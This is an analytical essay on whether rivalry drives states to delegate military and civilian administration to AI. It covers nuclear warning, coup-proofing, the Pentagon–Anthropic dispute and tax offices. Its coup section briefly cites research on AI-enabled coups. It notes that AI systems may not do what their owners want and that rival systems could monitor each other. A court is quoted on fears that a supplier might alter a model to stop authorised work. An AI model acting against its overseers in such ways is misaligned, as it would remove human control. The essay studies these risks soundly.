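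An AI system that merged all the sensor data into one assessment could remove the check provided by comparing independent sources. Suppose satellites and radars each falsely report a large attack for one hour a year. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 8,760 years. But if one program combines both sources and wrongly reports an attack for one hour a year, the president will get a false warning that appears confirmed every year. Also sending the raw data to people separately would preserve most of the protection, provided that they still have the training and time to read it.

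People may also stop looking for errors. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces, and think fluent language models worsen it by seeming to reason as people do. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. A president with twelve minutes to decide can't question much of it. Brown and Lewis propose giving the president more time by planning to wait days before retaliating, which is already possible because submarines can survive an attack. This would do more to keep a person in control of the decision than a rule that a person must press the button.

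### How much this says about conventional war

Most of the reasons for caution about nuclear launch are weaker on an ordinary battlefield. A drone that attacks the wrong truck may kill innocent people, but the mistake won't lead to the destruction of the country that sent it. In a war like the one in Ukraine, operators can also learn quickly from mistakes, and the seconds a human decision takes may matter. During the Cold War, navies gave missile defence to machines while presidents kept control of nuclear launch, so a state can do both. The nuclear record is therefore poor evidence that armies will keep a person in charge of each drone strike.

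The nuclear case is much better evidence about large, rare and irreversible decisions, such as whether to start a war or bomb a nuclear power's capital. As with a nuclear launch, a false alarm could be ruinous and feedback would be scarce. A government could also usually spend an hour deciding without losing much.

Delegating conventional military decisions to software can affect nuclear decisions, however. An automated conventional campaign might destroy a radar that the enemy also uses for nuclear warning, and the enemy's leader might then have only minutes to judge whether a nuclear attack was coming. Leaders in both countries would still have launch authority, but they would be deciding whether to launch in a crisis that software had created.

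## Service cultures, coup-proofing and civilian control

Rivalry can force states to delegate decisions to AI only if domestic institutions are too weak to sustain a refusal. Officers may resist automation because it threatens their work, rulers because they fear their own armies, and legislators because they want a person to be accountable for each use of force. All three groups have also pushed for automation when it suited them.

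### How promotion protects a service's habits

Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, argued in *The Masks of War* (1989) that the American armed services' ideas of themselves explain what they buy better than official strategy does. The Navy reveres tradition and counts its strength in ships, while the Army thinks first of its soldiers. The Air Force identifies with advanced aircraft and would rather have a few excellent ones than many ordinary ones.

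Promotion keeps such a service culture going. An officer who flies fighters well commands a squadron, then a wing, and finally sits on the boards that choose the next colonels and helps decide what the service asks industry to build. Even a small bias adds up over a career. If boards promoted 60 per cent of fighter pilots and 50 per cent of drone pilots at each of four steps, about 13 per cent of the fighter pilots would reach the top, but only about 6 per cent of the drone pilots.

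### The US Air Force and unpiloted aircraft

The US Air Force's Lightning Bug drones flew more than 3,400 missions over Southeast Asia between 1964 and 1975, mostly to take photographs, but the service gave them up within a few years of the war. Thomas Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs* (2010) finds that the service spent heavily on drones, often in secret, and dropped many because they cost too much or worked badly. He disagrees with the many people who blame the pilots who ran the Air Force.

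The evidence for cultural resistance is stronger after 1994, when the Predator first flew. This slow drone could watch one place for most of a day. By October 2000, Congress was impatient enough to write into law a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unpiloted by 2010. The Air Force first fired a missile from a Predator in February 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan that October.

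Commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq wanted far more drones than the Air Force supplied. In April 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been "like pulling teeth". Two months later he dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff, officially for the mishandling of nuclear weapons. The new chief of staff, Norton Schwartz, was the first who hadn't made his career in fighters or bombers. In 2009 the service trained more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots combined.

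The resistance lasted about seven years into a war, and a determined defence secretary had to help end it. Some of it continued after he left office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that drone pilots had done worse than average on 20 of 24 promotion boards since 2006. The Pentagon created a medal for drone crews and cyber specialists in February 2013 and cancelled it two months later, after veterans objected that it ranked above medals for people who had risked their lives.

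The Air Force also gave up much less than it seemed to, because it took the pilot out of the aircraft but kept an officer flying it from the ground. That officer landed the Predator by hand, while the Army let enlisted soldiers supervise similar drones that landed themselves. A service can therefore adopt equipment it opposed and still keep its people in charge of the decisions.

The Navy found another compromise. It had planned a semi-autonomous combat drone, but *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) describes how the Navy repeatedly changed the requirements and cut back the drone's ability to strike. Congress, government auditors and suppliers objected. The Navy ended up with a drone that refuels piloted fighters, which extends their range without taking over any of the pilots' combat work. This fits Builder's theory well, although the Navy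 also needed tankers.

Military culture can start to favour automation once some officers owe their careers to it. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed an American command for robotics and autonomous systems, with its own role in training and doctrine, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Officers in such a command would probably lobby for more machine autonomy as hard as pilots once lobbied for crewed aircraft.

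### What officers think of AI

For *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed more than 450 American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. Most preferred a piloted aircraft to a drone when friendly troops were close to the enemy. They seem to have wanted someone overhead who shared some of the danger. Distrust of software doesn't explain the preference, because a person was flying the drone too.

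In *AI and the future of warfare* (2023), Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, described a survey experiment on officers at the army and naval war colleges. He varied the features of imaginary AI-enabled weapons to test the officers' attitudes. Officers trusted the weapons more if they were precise and non-lethal and if a human oversaw them, but some supported using weapons they didn't trust. The sample was a small group of mid-career and senior officers, so the exact levels of trust mean little. But if officers will go along with a system they distrust, their distrust won't slow delegation much.

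Officers' distrust of AI may also disappear too easily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to be wary of its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more balanced trust and caution better. The participants were members of the public, but if officers are similar, a short course on AI could lead sceptical officers to rely on it too much.

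Combat experience doesn't always make officers trust human judgement either. Ray Ramos led a platoon of American Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire on the wrong position after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos concludes that AI might have caught the contradictions but should not make the decision, because close combat among civilians requires judging intent. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or in the air. This is one officer's view, but it matches the war-college results, since he objects to AI without human oversight.

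### Rulers who prefer a weaker army

Some rulers have more to fear from their own officers than from a foreign enemy. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the governments of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia protected themselves against coups. They gave relatives and members of trusted groups command of the units that could reach the palace. They also built a second armed force to balance the regular army, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

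These measures make an army worse at fighting. An officer promoted for loyalty may not know how to run a battle. Restricting officers' contact with neighbouring units makes it harder for them to plot together, but also harder to support one another under attack. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge compares how armies handle promotion, training, command and information, and finds that regimes afraid of coups often chose practices that hurt them on the battlefield.

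Iraq shows how tight political control can weaken an army, and how long a ruler may tolerate that. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 with an army whose officers had little freedom to act without Baghdad's approval. It fought poorly for more than five years. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, he let selected units train seriously, promote able officers and use their initiative. In April 1988 they retook Faw in under two days. Chemical weapons and greater numbers helped, but Talmadge's comparison makes a strong case that the new practices did too.

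A ruler can rationally accept a weaker army in return for a lower risk of a coup. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count 227 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 in *Global Instances of Coups* (2011). The four violent state deaths that Fazal identifies since 1945 all fall in the same period. Suppose a ruler faces a yearly risk of 3 per cent for a coup and 0.05 per cent for foreign conquest, which is close to the averages for those years. Halving the coup risk would lower it by 1.5 percentage points. Even if the weaker army made conquest ten times as likely, the risk of conquest would rise by only 0.45 points.

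The Assad family kept a coup-proofed army in Syria from 1970 to 2024, and foreign rivalry did not force it to build a better one. The army lost to Israel in 1973 and 1982, but the family stayed in power. Syrian rebels eventually overthrew the family, eleven days after they began an offensive.

AI command systems would often require units to share information, which coup-proofing forbids. A ruler who won't let two divisions share a radio network is unlikely to let their commanders share a system like Maven. Such rulers would probably buy AI but keep it away from most of their officers.

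### Machines as a defence against coups

The opposite prediction is equally plausible. A coup needs people to carry it out, and so does putting one down. In August 1991 Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, which helped to defeat the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Armed drones would carry out such an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a long-standing limit on leaders, their need for human cooperation. An insecure ruler might therefore automate the palace guard even without a foreign enemy.

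But the ruler would then depend on whoever writes and updates the software. An engineer with the right password might redirect every drone at once, while a general leading a coup may have only a regiment. The AI systems also might not always do what their owner wants. Rulers could buy rival systems from different suppliers and have them monitor each other, as they did with armies.

The best evidence for the internal motive comes from policing. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after political unrest, and that these purchases then reduced unrest. But this evidence concerns surveillance of the public, not of the officers who command military forces.

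Researchers could test which prediction is right for armies by looking at where insecure rulers put their autonomous weapons. If fear of coups holds AI back, these rulers should automate less than secure rulers who face similar foreign threats, and should restrict the data that regular units share. If fear of coups drives automation, the first systems should go to guard units near the capital, and purchases should rise after a failed coup, even if foreign threats have not grown. A ruler could also do both, by automating the guard and keeping the regular army backward. Such a ruler would delegate to AI for internal control while accepting weakness against other states.

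### Congress as brake and accelerator

American legislators have recently tried to both restrain and speed up military AI in the same bill. The Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 would write the existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define it in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force.

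The same draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association also points out that the testing office that would check these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A cut that large would weaken any safeguard that depends on the office.

Democratic leaders had written most of the AI rules, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Then Democrats blocked the Senate bill in July to protest the war in Iran. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 and tied it to a disputed voting law. Disputes over other issues were enough to delay the limits on AI. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits.

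Other legislators mainly want the services to move faster. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields". It recommends about $92 billion above the discretionary request for priorities that include drones. But the services don't always deliver what Congress funds. They missed the goal it set in 2000 for unpiloted strike aircraft.

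### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

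The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Hegseth and Trump also banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei said the notice Anthropic received was narrower, covering only Claude's direct use in military contracts, as reported in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

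Two federal courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that they were "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In Washington, an appeals court considered a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. The court refused to suspend the exclusion in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels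 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

The Pentagon replaced Claude without waiting for the courts to finish. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials were moving classified work to other frontier models tuned for military use. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The change took seven months, a month longer than ordered. Each replacement had to pass security reviews, and Scientific American notes that operators who had learned how Claude fails would have to learn how another model fails.

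Each side had a reasonable concern. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier the military relies on shouldn't control which lawful missions its product performs. An army can't plan a campaign around software that its maker might restrict halfway through. But the department could have met that concern by ending its contracts. Banning unrelated business looks much more like punishment, and critics objected that the government had written the supply-chain rule to address sabotage by foreign adversaries.

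Anthropic's refusal didn't prevent any military use of AI, because other companies were ready to supply it. One company's limits do little to constrain a customer that can buy from another. Limits might work better if every leading company adopted the same ones, but each would then have a commercial reason to abandon them.

The dispute raises another problem for the argument from rivalry. The United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, while Maven still relied on Claude. Claude couldn't fire weapons, so Anthropic's two limits seem to have hindered the campaign little. A government that put military advantage first would presumably have kept a useful model through the war and argued about the terms later. The US government started to remove Claude because it cared more about who set the terms. Officials may also have expected the replacements to be nearly as good, in which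 case they were giving up less military advantage than it seems.

### Using firms' skill and controlling them

Johansen and Kruck explain such conflicts as a trade-off. A state wants to use the skill of private AI firms, which is greatest when the state leaves them alone, but it also wants to control what they build and who uses it. Fast technical change makes the firms' skill more valuable, and strong rivalry with another power makes control more urgent. Johansen and Kruck divide American policy on autonomous weapons since the 1990s into four periods.

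| Period | Technical change | Rivalry with China | Main way of controlling firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Joint projects |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Loose and mostly voluntary rules |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Building the government's own capacity |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Strict rules with penalties |

Four periods in one country are thin support for Johansen and Kruck's theory, and their classification of one period is doubtful. They call technical change in the later 2010s moderate, mainly because patents and computing power grew no faster than before, but those years produced much of the research behind today's language models. Still, they published the theory four months before Hegseth's ultimatum, and it fits what followed. The government imposed a strict rule with a penalty and lost access to a skilled supplier.

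The US government can't easily escape the trade-off by building its own models. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. In China, by contrast, Segal writes that the Communist Party clearly commands the technology firms. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the army in public, so this check may hardly exist there.

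Government control of AI firms is also different from human control of AI. The Pentagon took more control over a supplier to remove that supplier's limit on autonomous weapons. Rivalry can therefore lead a state to tighten its control over AI companies while delegating more decisions to their systems.

### Resistance under serious threat

Posen's theory predicts that civilians will overrule a reluctant service when a foreign threat grows, and the record on service culture mostly supports it. Gates overruled the Air Force during two wars, neither of which threatened the United States with conquest. A larger threat should lead civilians to step in sooner. Legal limits also weaken in wartime. In April the Washington court weighed Anthropic's financial loss against interfering with military AI "during an active military conflict" and sided with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's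 *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Leaders can fear a coup even when they are threatened with conquest. Hussein relaxed his control of the army in 1986 only after years of war, and only for selected units. In 2003, as American forces advanced on Baghdad, he still kept the regular army and most of the Republican Guard out of the city because he feared what they might do there. Civilians who overrule a military service also have an interest in keeping the highest decisions for themselves. A frightened government will probably impose automation over the objections of pilots and suppliers, while its leaders keep control of any decision that could lead to their losing power.

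## Whether rivalry reaches civilian administration

Rivalry affects a tax office much less directly than an army. It forces states to delegate civilian administration to AI only if AI improves administration, better administration brings a state more revenue, growth or soldiers, and these make it so much stronger that its rivals must match it. A ship that fires too late at a missile can sink within a minute, while a slow tax office loses a little money every year, which foreign governments may never notice.

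### War and the tax collector

This chain of effects has occurred before. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) describes how a century of wars, mostly against France, gave Britain an unusually good tax administration. Average yearly tax revenue rose from about £3.6 million in the war of 1689 to 1697 to about £12 million in the American war of 1775 to 1783. The revenue departments grew from about 2,500 full-time staff to 8,300. Most of the new staff collected the excise, a tax on goods such as beer and soap. Excise officers had to learn arithmetic. They walked a fixed round of breweries and workshops and wrote each measurement in a journal. Supervisors repeated some of the measurements unannounced and compared the figures. Lenders trusted this income, so Britain could borrow cheaply and match France in war, though France had about three times as many people.

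Prussia reformed faster, after Napoleon nearly destroyed it in 1806. It lost about half its territory and owed France an indemnity of 120 million francs. In 1808 it replaced overlapping departments with five ministries, each responsible for one subject, and in 1810 it introduced a general tax on businesses. But noble landowners kept their exemption from the land tax until 1861, so even this defeat didn't overcome every domestic interest.

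The United States turned its income tax into a mass tax during the Second World War. About 4 million people paid it in 1939 and over 40 million in 1945. From 1943 employers deducted it from wages, as they still do.

In *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that whether war led European states to build tax systems depended partly on how much money mattered to winning. Money made little difference to who won before about 1650. It mattered more as armies became expensive, and then the rulers of fairly united countries built tax systems, while rulers of divided ones tended to drop out of the competition. If AI makes military power depend more on paying for chips and power stations, the pressure on tax offices could grow again.

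### Where the chain is slow or weak

Badly administered states have lasted a long time. The French monarchy sold tens of thousands of public offices and let private contractors collect many of its taxes, yet France remained the strongest land power in Europe for most of the period Brewer describes. Debt helped bring down the monarchy in 1789, but no rival conquered France, and its armies soon dominated the continent. Britain's customs service kept many well-paid posts that involved no work, even during the wars that led Britain to build up its excise.

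War also does little to improve administration if a government can pay for it without raising domestic taxes. Miguel Centeno argues in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that Latin American governments financed their wars largely with loans and customs duties, and ended up with more debt but hardly better tax offices. Rich countries today can borrow far more easily than those governments could.

Many of the best-known civil service reforms had domestic causes. The United States began to hire officials by examination under the Pendleton Act of 1883, after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield, and it faced no serious foreign threat at the time. In Britain, the Northcote–Trevelyan report recommended competitive examinations in 1854, mainly to end patronage appointments. Scandals over army supplies in the Crimean War strengthened the reformers a little. The government set up a commission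 to test candidates in 1855, but it didn't require open competition for most departments until 1870.

A tax office's performance may matter little to national power in the short run. For example, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, lost a net 28 per cent of its staff between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for tax administration. About a third of the agents who audit taxpayers left. Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in a year. But total tax collections reached a record $5.3 trillion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). The $3.5 billion fall in audit revenue was about 0.07 per cent of that total.

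The full loss could be larger and take longer to appear, because people pay taxes partly because they fear an audit. The loss could also be temporary. Treasury officials told Reuters that revenue from all enforcement rose 12 per cent in the first five months of the next fiscal year (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald).

The armed forces would also receive only a small share of the gains from a large improvement. Americans fail to pay an estimated $696 billion of the taxes they owe each year. If AI helped to collect a tenth of that, the government would gain about $70 billion. If it spent this money as it spends the rest, roughly an eighth, or $9 billion, would go to defence, raising the defence budget by about 1 per cent. A government at war would spend more of it on weapons. In peacetime, a 1 per cent increase would not force a rival to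 automate its own tax office.

### McBride's case for bureaucracy

The best statement of the opposite view is McBride's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (2025). McBride, who advises on technology and geopolitics at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks that people who study the AI race focus too much on chips, energy and talent and too little on the officials who have to put them to use. A capable bureaucracy could carry out a huge project, such as doubling a country's electricity generation, or manage an economy that AI had disrupted. It could also help a government make defence decisions faster.

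In this account states compete largely through exports and standards. India has persuaded many developing countries to adopt its digital public services, and China has sold its "smart city" systems abroad. If the United States and the European Union both fail to invest, McBride expects China to build the infrastructure for most of the world's digital governments. A country that fell behind would lose influence, and perhaps some security if a rival supplied the systems its partners depended on, but losing would not put it in danger of conquest.

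McBride is probably right about electricity. A government that approves power stations and transmission lines quickly can support more data centres within a few years, so faster approvals strengthen a state sooner than better tax administration does. In 2024 China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States did, though cheap equipment and state-owned companies surely explain more of that than efficient permitting does.

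The rest of the case is weaker, and some of McBride's own examples count against it. The United States leads in AI but lacks a clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy, while the European Union has some of the world's best digital governments and depends on American technology. Good administration has so far had little to do with leadership in AI. McBride calls the transformation of bureaucracy "inevitable" but offers no evidence that a government that declined it would suffer serious harm.

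### What governments have automated

The announcements are much more ambitious than the systems in use.

| Government | Task | Status | Degree of delegation | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, General Services Administration | Repetitive office work | Partly working | Mostly clerical steps | Savings |
| United States, IRS | Answering taxpayers, detecting fraud | 49 uses running in June 2025, 77 in development | Mostly advice, though chatbots reply alone | Efficiency and compliance |
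| Albania | Awarding public contracts | Announced | Potentially high | Corruption |
| United Arab Emirates | Drafting laws, providing services | Announced, with parts working | Mostly advice | Speed and efficiency |
| Estonia | Offering family benefits | Working since 2019 | Unsupervised, within fixed rules | Service |
| China, Futian district of Shenzhen | Drafting documents, sorting residents' requests | Working since 2025 | Supervised | Efficiency |
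| Ukraine | Issuing certificates, updating military registers | Working | Officials still decide call-ups | Service, corruption and mobilisation |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs buildings and purchasing for the American government, wants to automate a million hours of work. Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* (2026) describes this as a yearly figure, but Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks 'million hours challenge,' scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) gives no period. In April 2026 the agency's deputy head, Michael Lynch, said staff had "identified" about 400,000 hours. FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* later reported Lynch as saying that AI had freed about 400,000 hours, and that employees had reported another 500,000 that the agency could save by simplifying or dropping tasks. The headline figure of 900,000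 hours therefore includes time that AI may not yet have saved.

Even the full target of a million hours a year is modest, equal to the work of about 550 full-time employees at about 1,800 hours each. GSA lost 40 per cent of its staff after October 2024 (Business of Government, 2026, *Weekly Roundup*), which is about 5,000 people. The agency presents AI as a way to move its remaining employees to more useful work. By November its purchasing arm was trying to recruit 1,000 people (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*), and Lynch was leaving the agency (Konkel, 2026, *GSA is losing a key digital modernization leader*).

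The staff cuts came from a domestic campaign to shrink the government. Twenty-two large agencies lost nearly 256,000 employees between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 11 per cent of the total, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The Department of Education shrank by over 45 per cent and the Department of Homeland Security by about 1 per cent. Concern about immigration explains this difference better than rivalry with China does. The government moved about 250 IRS criminal investigators at a time to immigration enforcement, according to Brookings' *Compliance and enforcement*.

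Staff cuts and low hiring at the IRS suggest that the US government does not believe its tax office will help decide the contest with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had hoped that an "AI boom" would make up for some of the losses at the IRS, FedScoop reported, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the cuts had made this harder. One research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI, and officials had no plan for replacing their skills. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) reports that the IRS hired one new revenue agent in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 370 in a normal year.

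Rivalry is among the official reasons for American AI policy as a whole. The rules for AI in federal agencies follow a 2025 order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". But GSA's FY 2026 strategic plan justifies the agency's own use of technology with savings for taxpayers and better service. Rivalry may have helped the agency get permission and cheap software, while the wish to cut costs determined what it did with them.

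In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that it would make public contracts free of corruption. Diella had previously helped citizens obtain documents online, and there is little public evidence that it awards contracts by itself. Three months later, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Automating the final decision won't stop officials from cheating if they can choose the data and the rules.

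The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that AI would help write and revise its laws, and officials expected this to speed up legislation by as much as 70 per cent. The emirate of Abu Dhabi set aside 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. The goal of being first involves some competition for status, but a country can lose that competition without putting itself in danger.

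Estonia has delegated more with simpler technology. When parents register a birth, software checks several state databases, works out which benefits the family can receive and offers them without an application. The software follows fixed rules and doesn't need machine learning. Estonia's fear of Russia led to a different project, a 2017 agreement to keep copies of essential state records in Luxembourg so that the government could go on working after an attack or occupation. Backing up these records didn't require Estonia to delegate any decisions.

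Ukraine offers the strongest evidence of a link between administration and fighting power. In May 2024 it introduced Reserve+, an app that lets people liable for military service update their records, and about 3 million used it in the first two months. Draft offices could then find people whose addresses had been out of date for years. But Ukraine's main public services app, Diia, launched in 2020, before the full-scale invasion, and grew out of an election promise to make government convenient and less corrupt.

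### Niu's "Chancellor Trap"

A government can lose control of its administration without any foreign rival. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that the power to govern tends to move to whoever selects the information and prepares the drafts, even when the ruler still signs every decision.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor of China abolished the post of chief minister to rule alone, but no emperor could read all the reports from the provinces. Secretaries began to attach a slip with a suggested reply to each document. An emperor who rejected the suggestion had to study the case and write another reply, so he usually accepted the suggestion. An official who receives a fluent draft from a language model faces the same choice, because checking the draft properly can take as long as writing it.

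In another of Niu's cases, Tang emperors after a great rebellion in the eighth century needed to send orders to their commanders faster than the regular bureaucracy could manage, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and a famine report that reached him after he had approved a campaign could no longer affect that decision. Here the need for speed in war did lead rulers to delegate, and they lost power at home as a result.

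Niu also tests whether digital administration makes failures harder to see, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score for online government services rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that a public database recorded any AI-related incident there the next year was about 10 percentage points lower. Niu finds no clear link between the score and the number of incidents per person.

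This evidence is weak because it covers only ten countries and the main estimate falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Niu accepts that better digital services might prevent failures rather than hide them, but two scandals make it believable that they hide them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system that helped to brand innocent parents as fraudsters. Both countries had excellent digital services, yet both schemes ran for years before the government stopped them. The two governments wanted to save money and catch fraud, not keep up with a military rival.

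If Niu is right about the mechanism, staff cuts make it worse because they leave fewer experienced officials able to reject a bad draft. Niu proposes that systems keep a record of the documents they left out, and that officials explain important approvals before they take effect. These steps take time, but a tax office can usually spare it, since a foreign enemy gains nothing when a benefits decision takes an extra day.

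### A test across countries

Comparing threatened states with safe ones can help test whether rivalry drives automation in civilian offices as well as in armies. If it does, threatened states should start with civilian tasks that support national power, such as tax, procurement and border control. That order alone wouldn't show that rivalry was the cause, because a government with no enemies might also start with tax, where offices have large amounts of orderly data and better collection pays for itself. In surveys by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, roughly 70 per cent of tax administrations report using AI, and many of those countries are very safe.

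A better test would compare how fast automation grows in different tasks. Let ΔS be the rise in the share of decisions that software settles in tax, procurement and border control, and ΔH the rise in tasks that matter only at home, such as licensing restaurants. The effect of threat is then

(ΔS − ΔH) in threatened states − (ΔS − ΔH) in safe states.

Suppose that over five years the shares rise by 20 and 10 percentage points in threatened states and by 12 and 8 points in safe ones. The gap between the two shares then grows by 10 points in threatened states and 4 in safe ones, so the estimate is 6 points. The subtraction removes the effects of a country's general enthusiasm for technology and of the advantages that tax offices have everywhere. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a useful starting point because it suddenly raised the perceived threat in Estonia and Finland much more than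 in Portugal or New Zealand.

Nobody seems to have collected the data needed to test whether rivalry leads states to delegate civilian administration to AI. The nearest substitute is the United Nations index of digital government, which measures online services, internet access and education, but gives little information about who or what makes the decisions. Wealth explains a country's ranking much better than danger from other states does. The top five in 2024 were Denmark, Estonia, Singapore, South Korea and Iceland. Estonia and South Korea have dangerous neighbours, but Iceland is very safe. Pakistan, which has fought several wars with India, ranked 136th. Taiwan isn't ranked because it isn't a member of the United Nations.

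Ukraine is again the strongest case on the other side. It rose from 102nd to 5th place for online services between 2018 and 2024. By 2018 Russia had seized Crimea and was backing a war in eastern Ukraine, so the threat may well have contributed. But Ukraine was also trying to reduce corruption and qualify for EU membership, and one country's record isn't enough to separate these causes.

Official lists of AI systems could easily mislead, as the American ones show. The IRS list grew from 10 uses in 2022 to 126 in 2025. GAO found that 43 uses had begun before the first list appeared but were added only in 2023 or later, and that the list still omitted several tools for building criminal cases. The definition of AI also changed from year to year. A researcher who took the lists at face value would mistake better record-keeping for new automation, and might then attribute it to a foreign crisis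 that happened in the same period.
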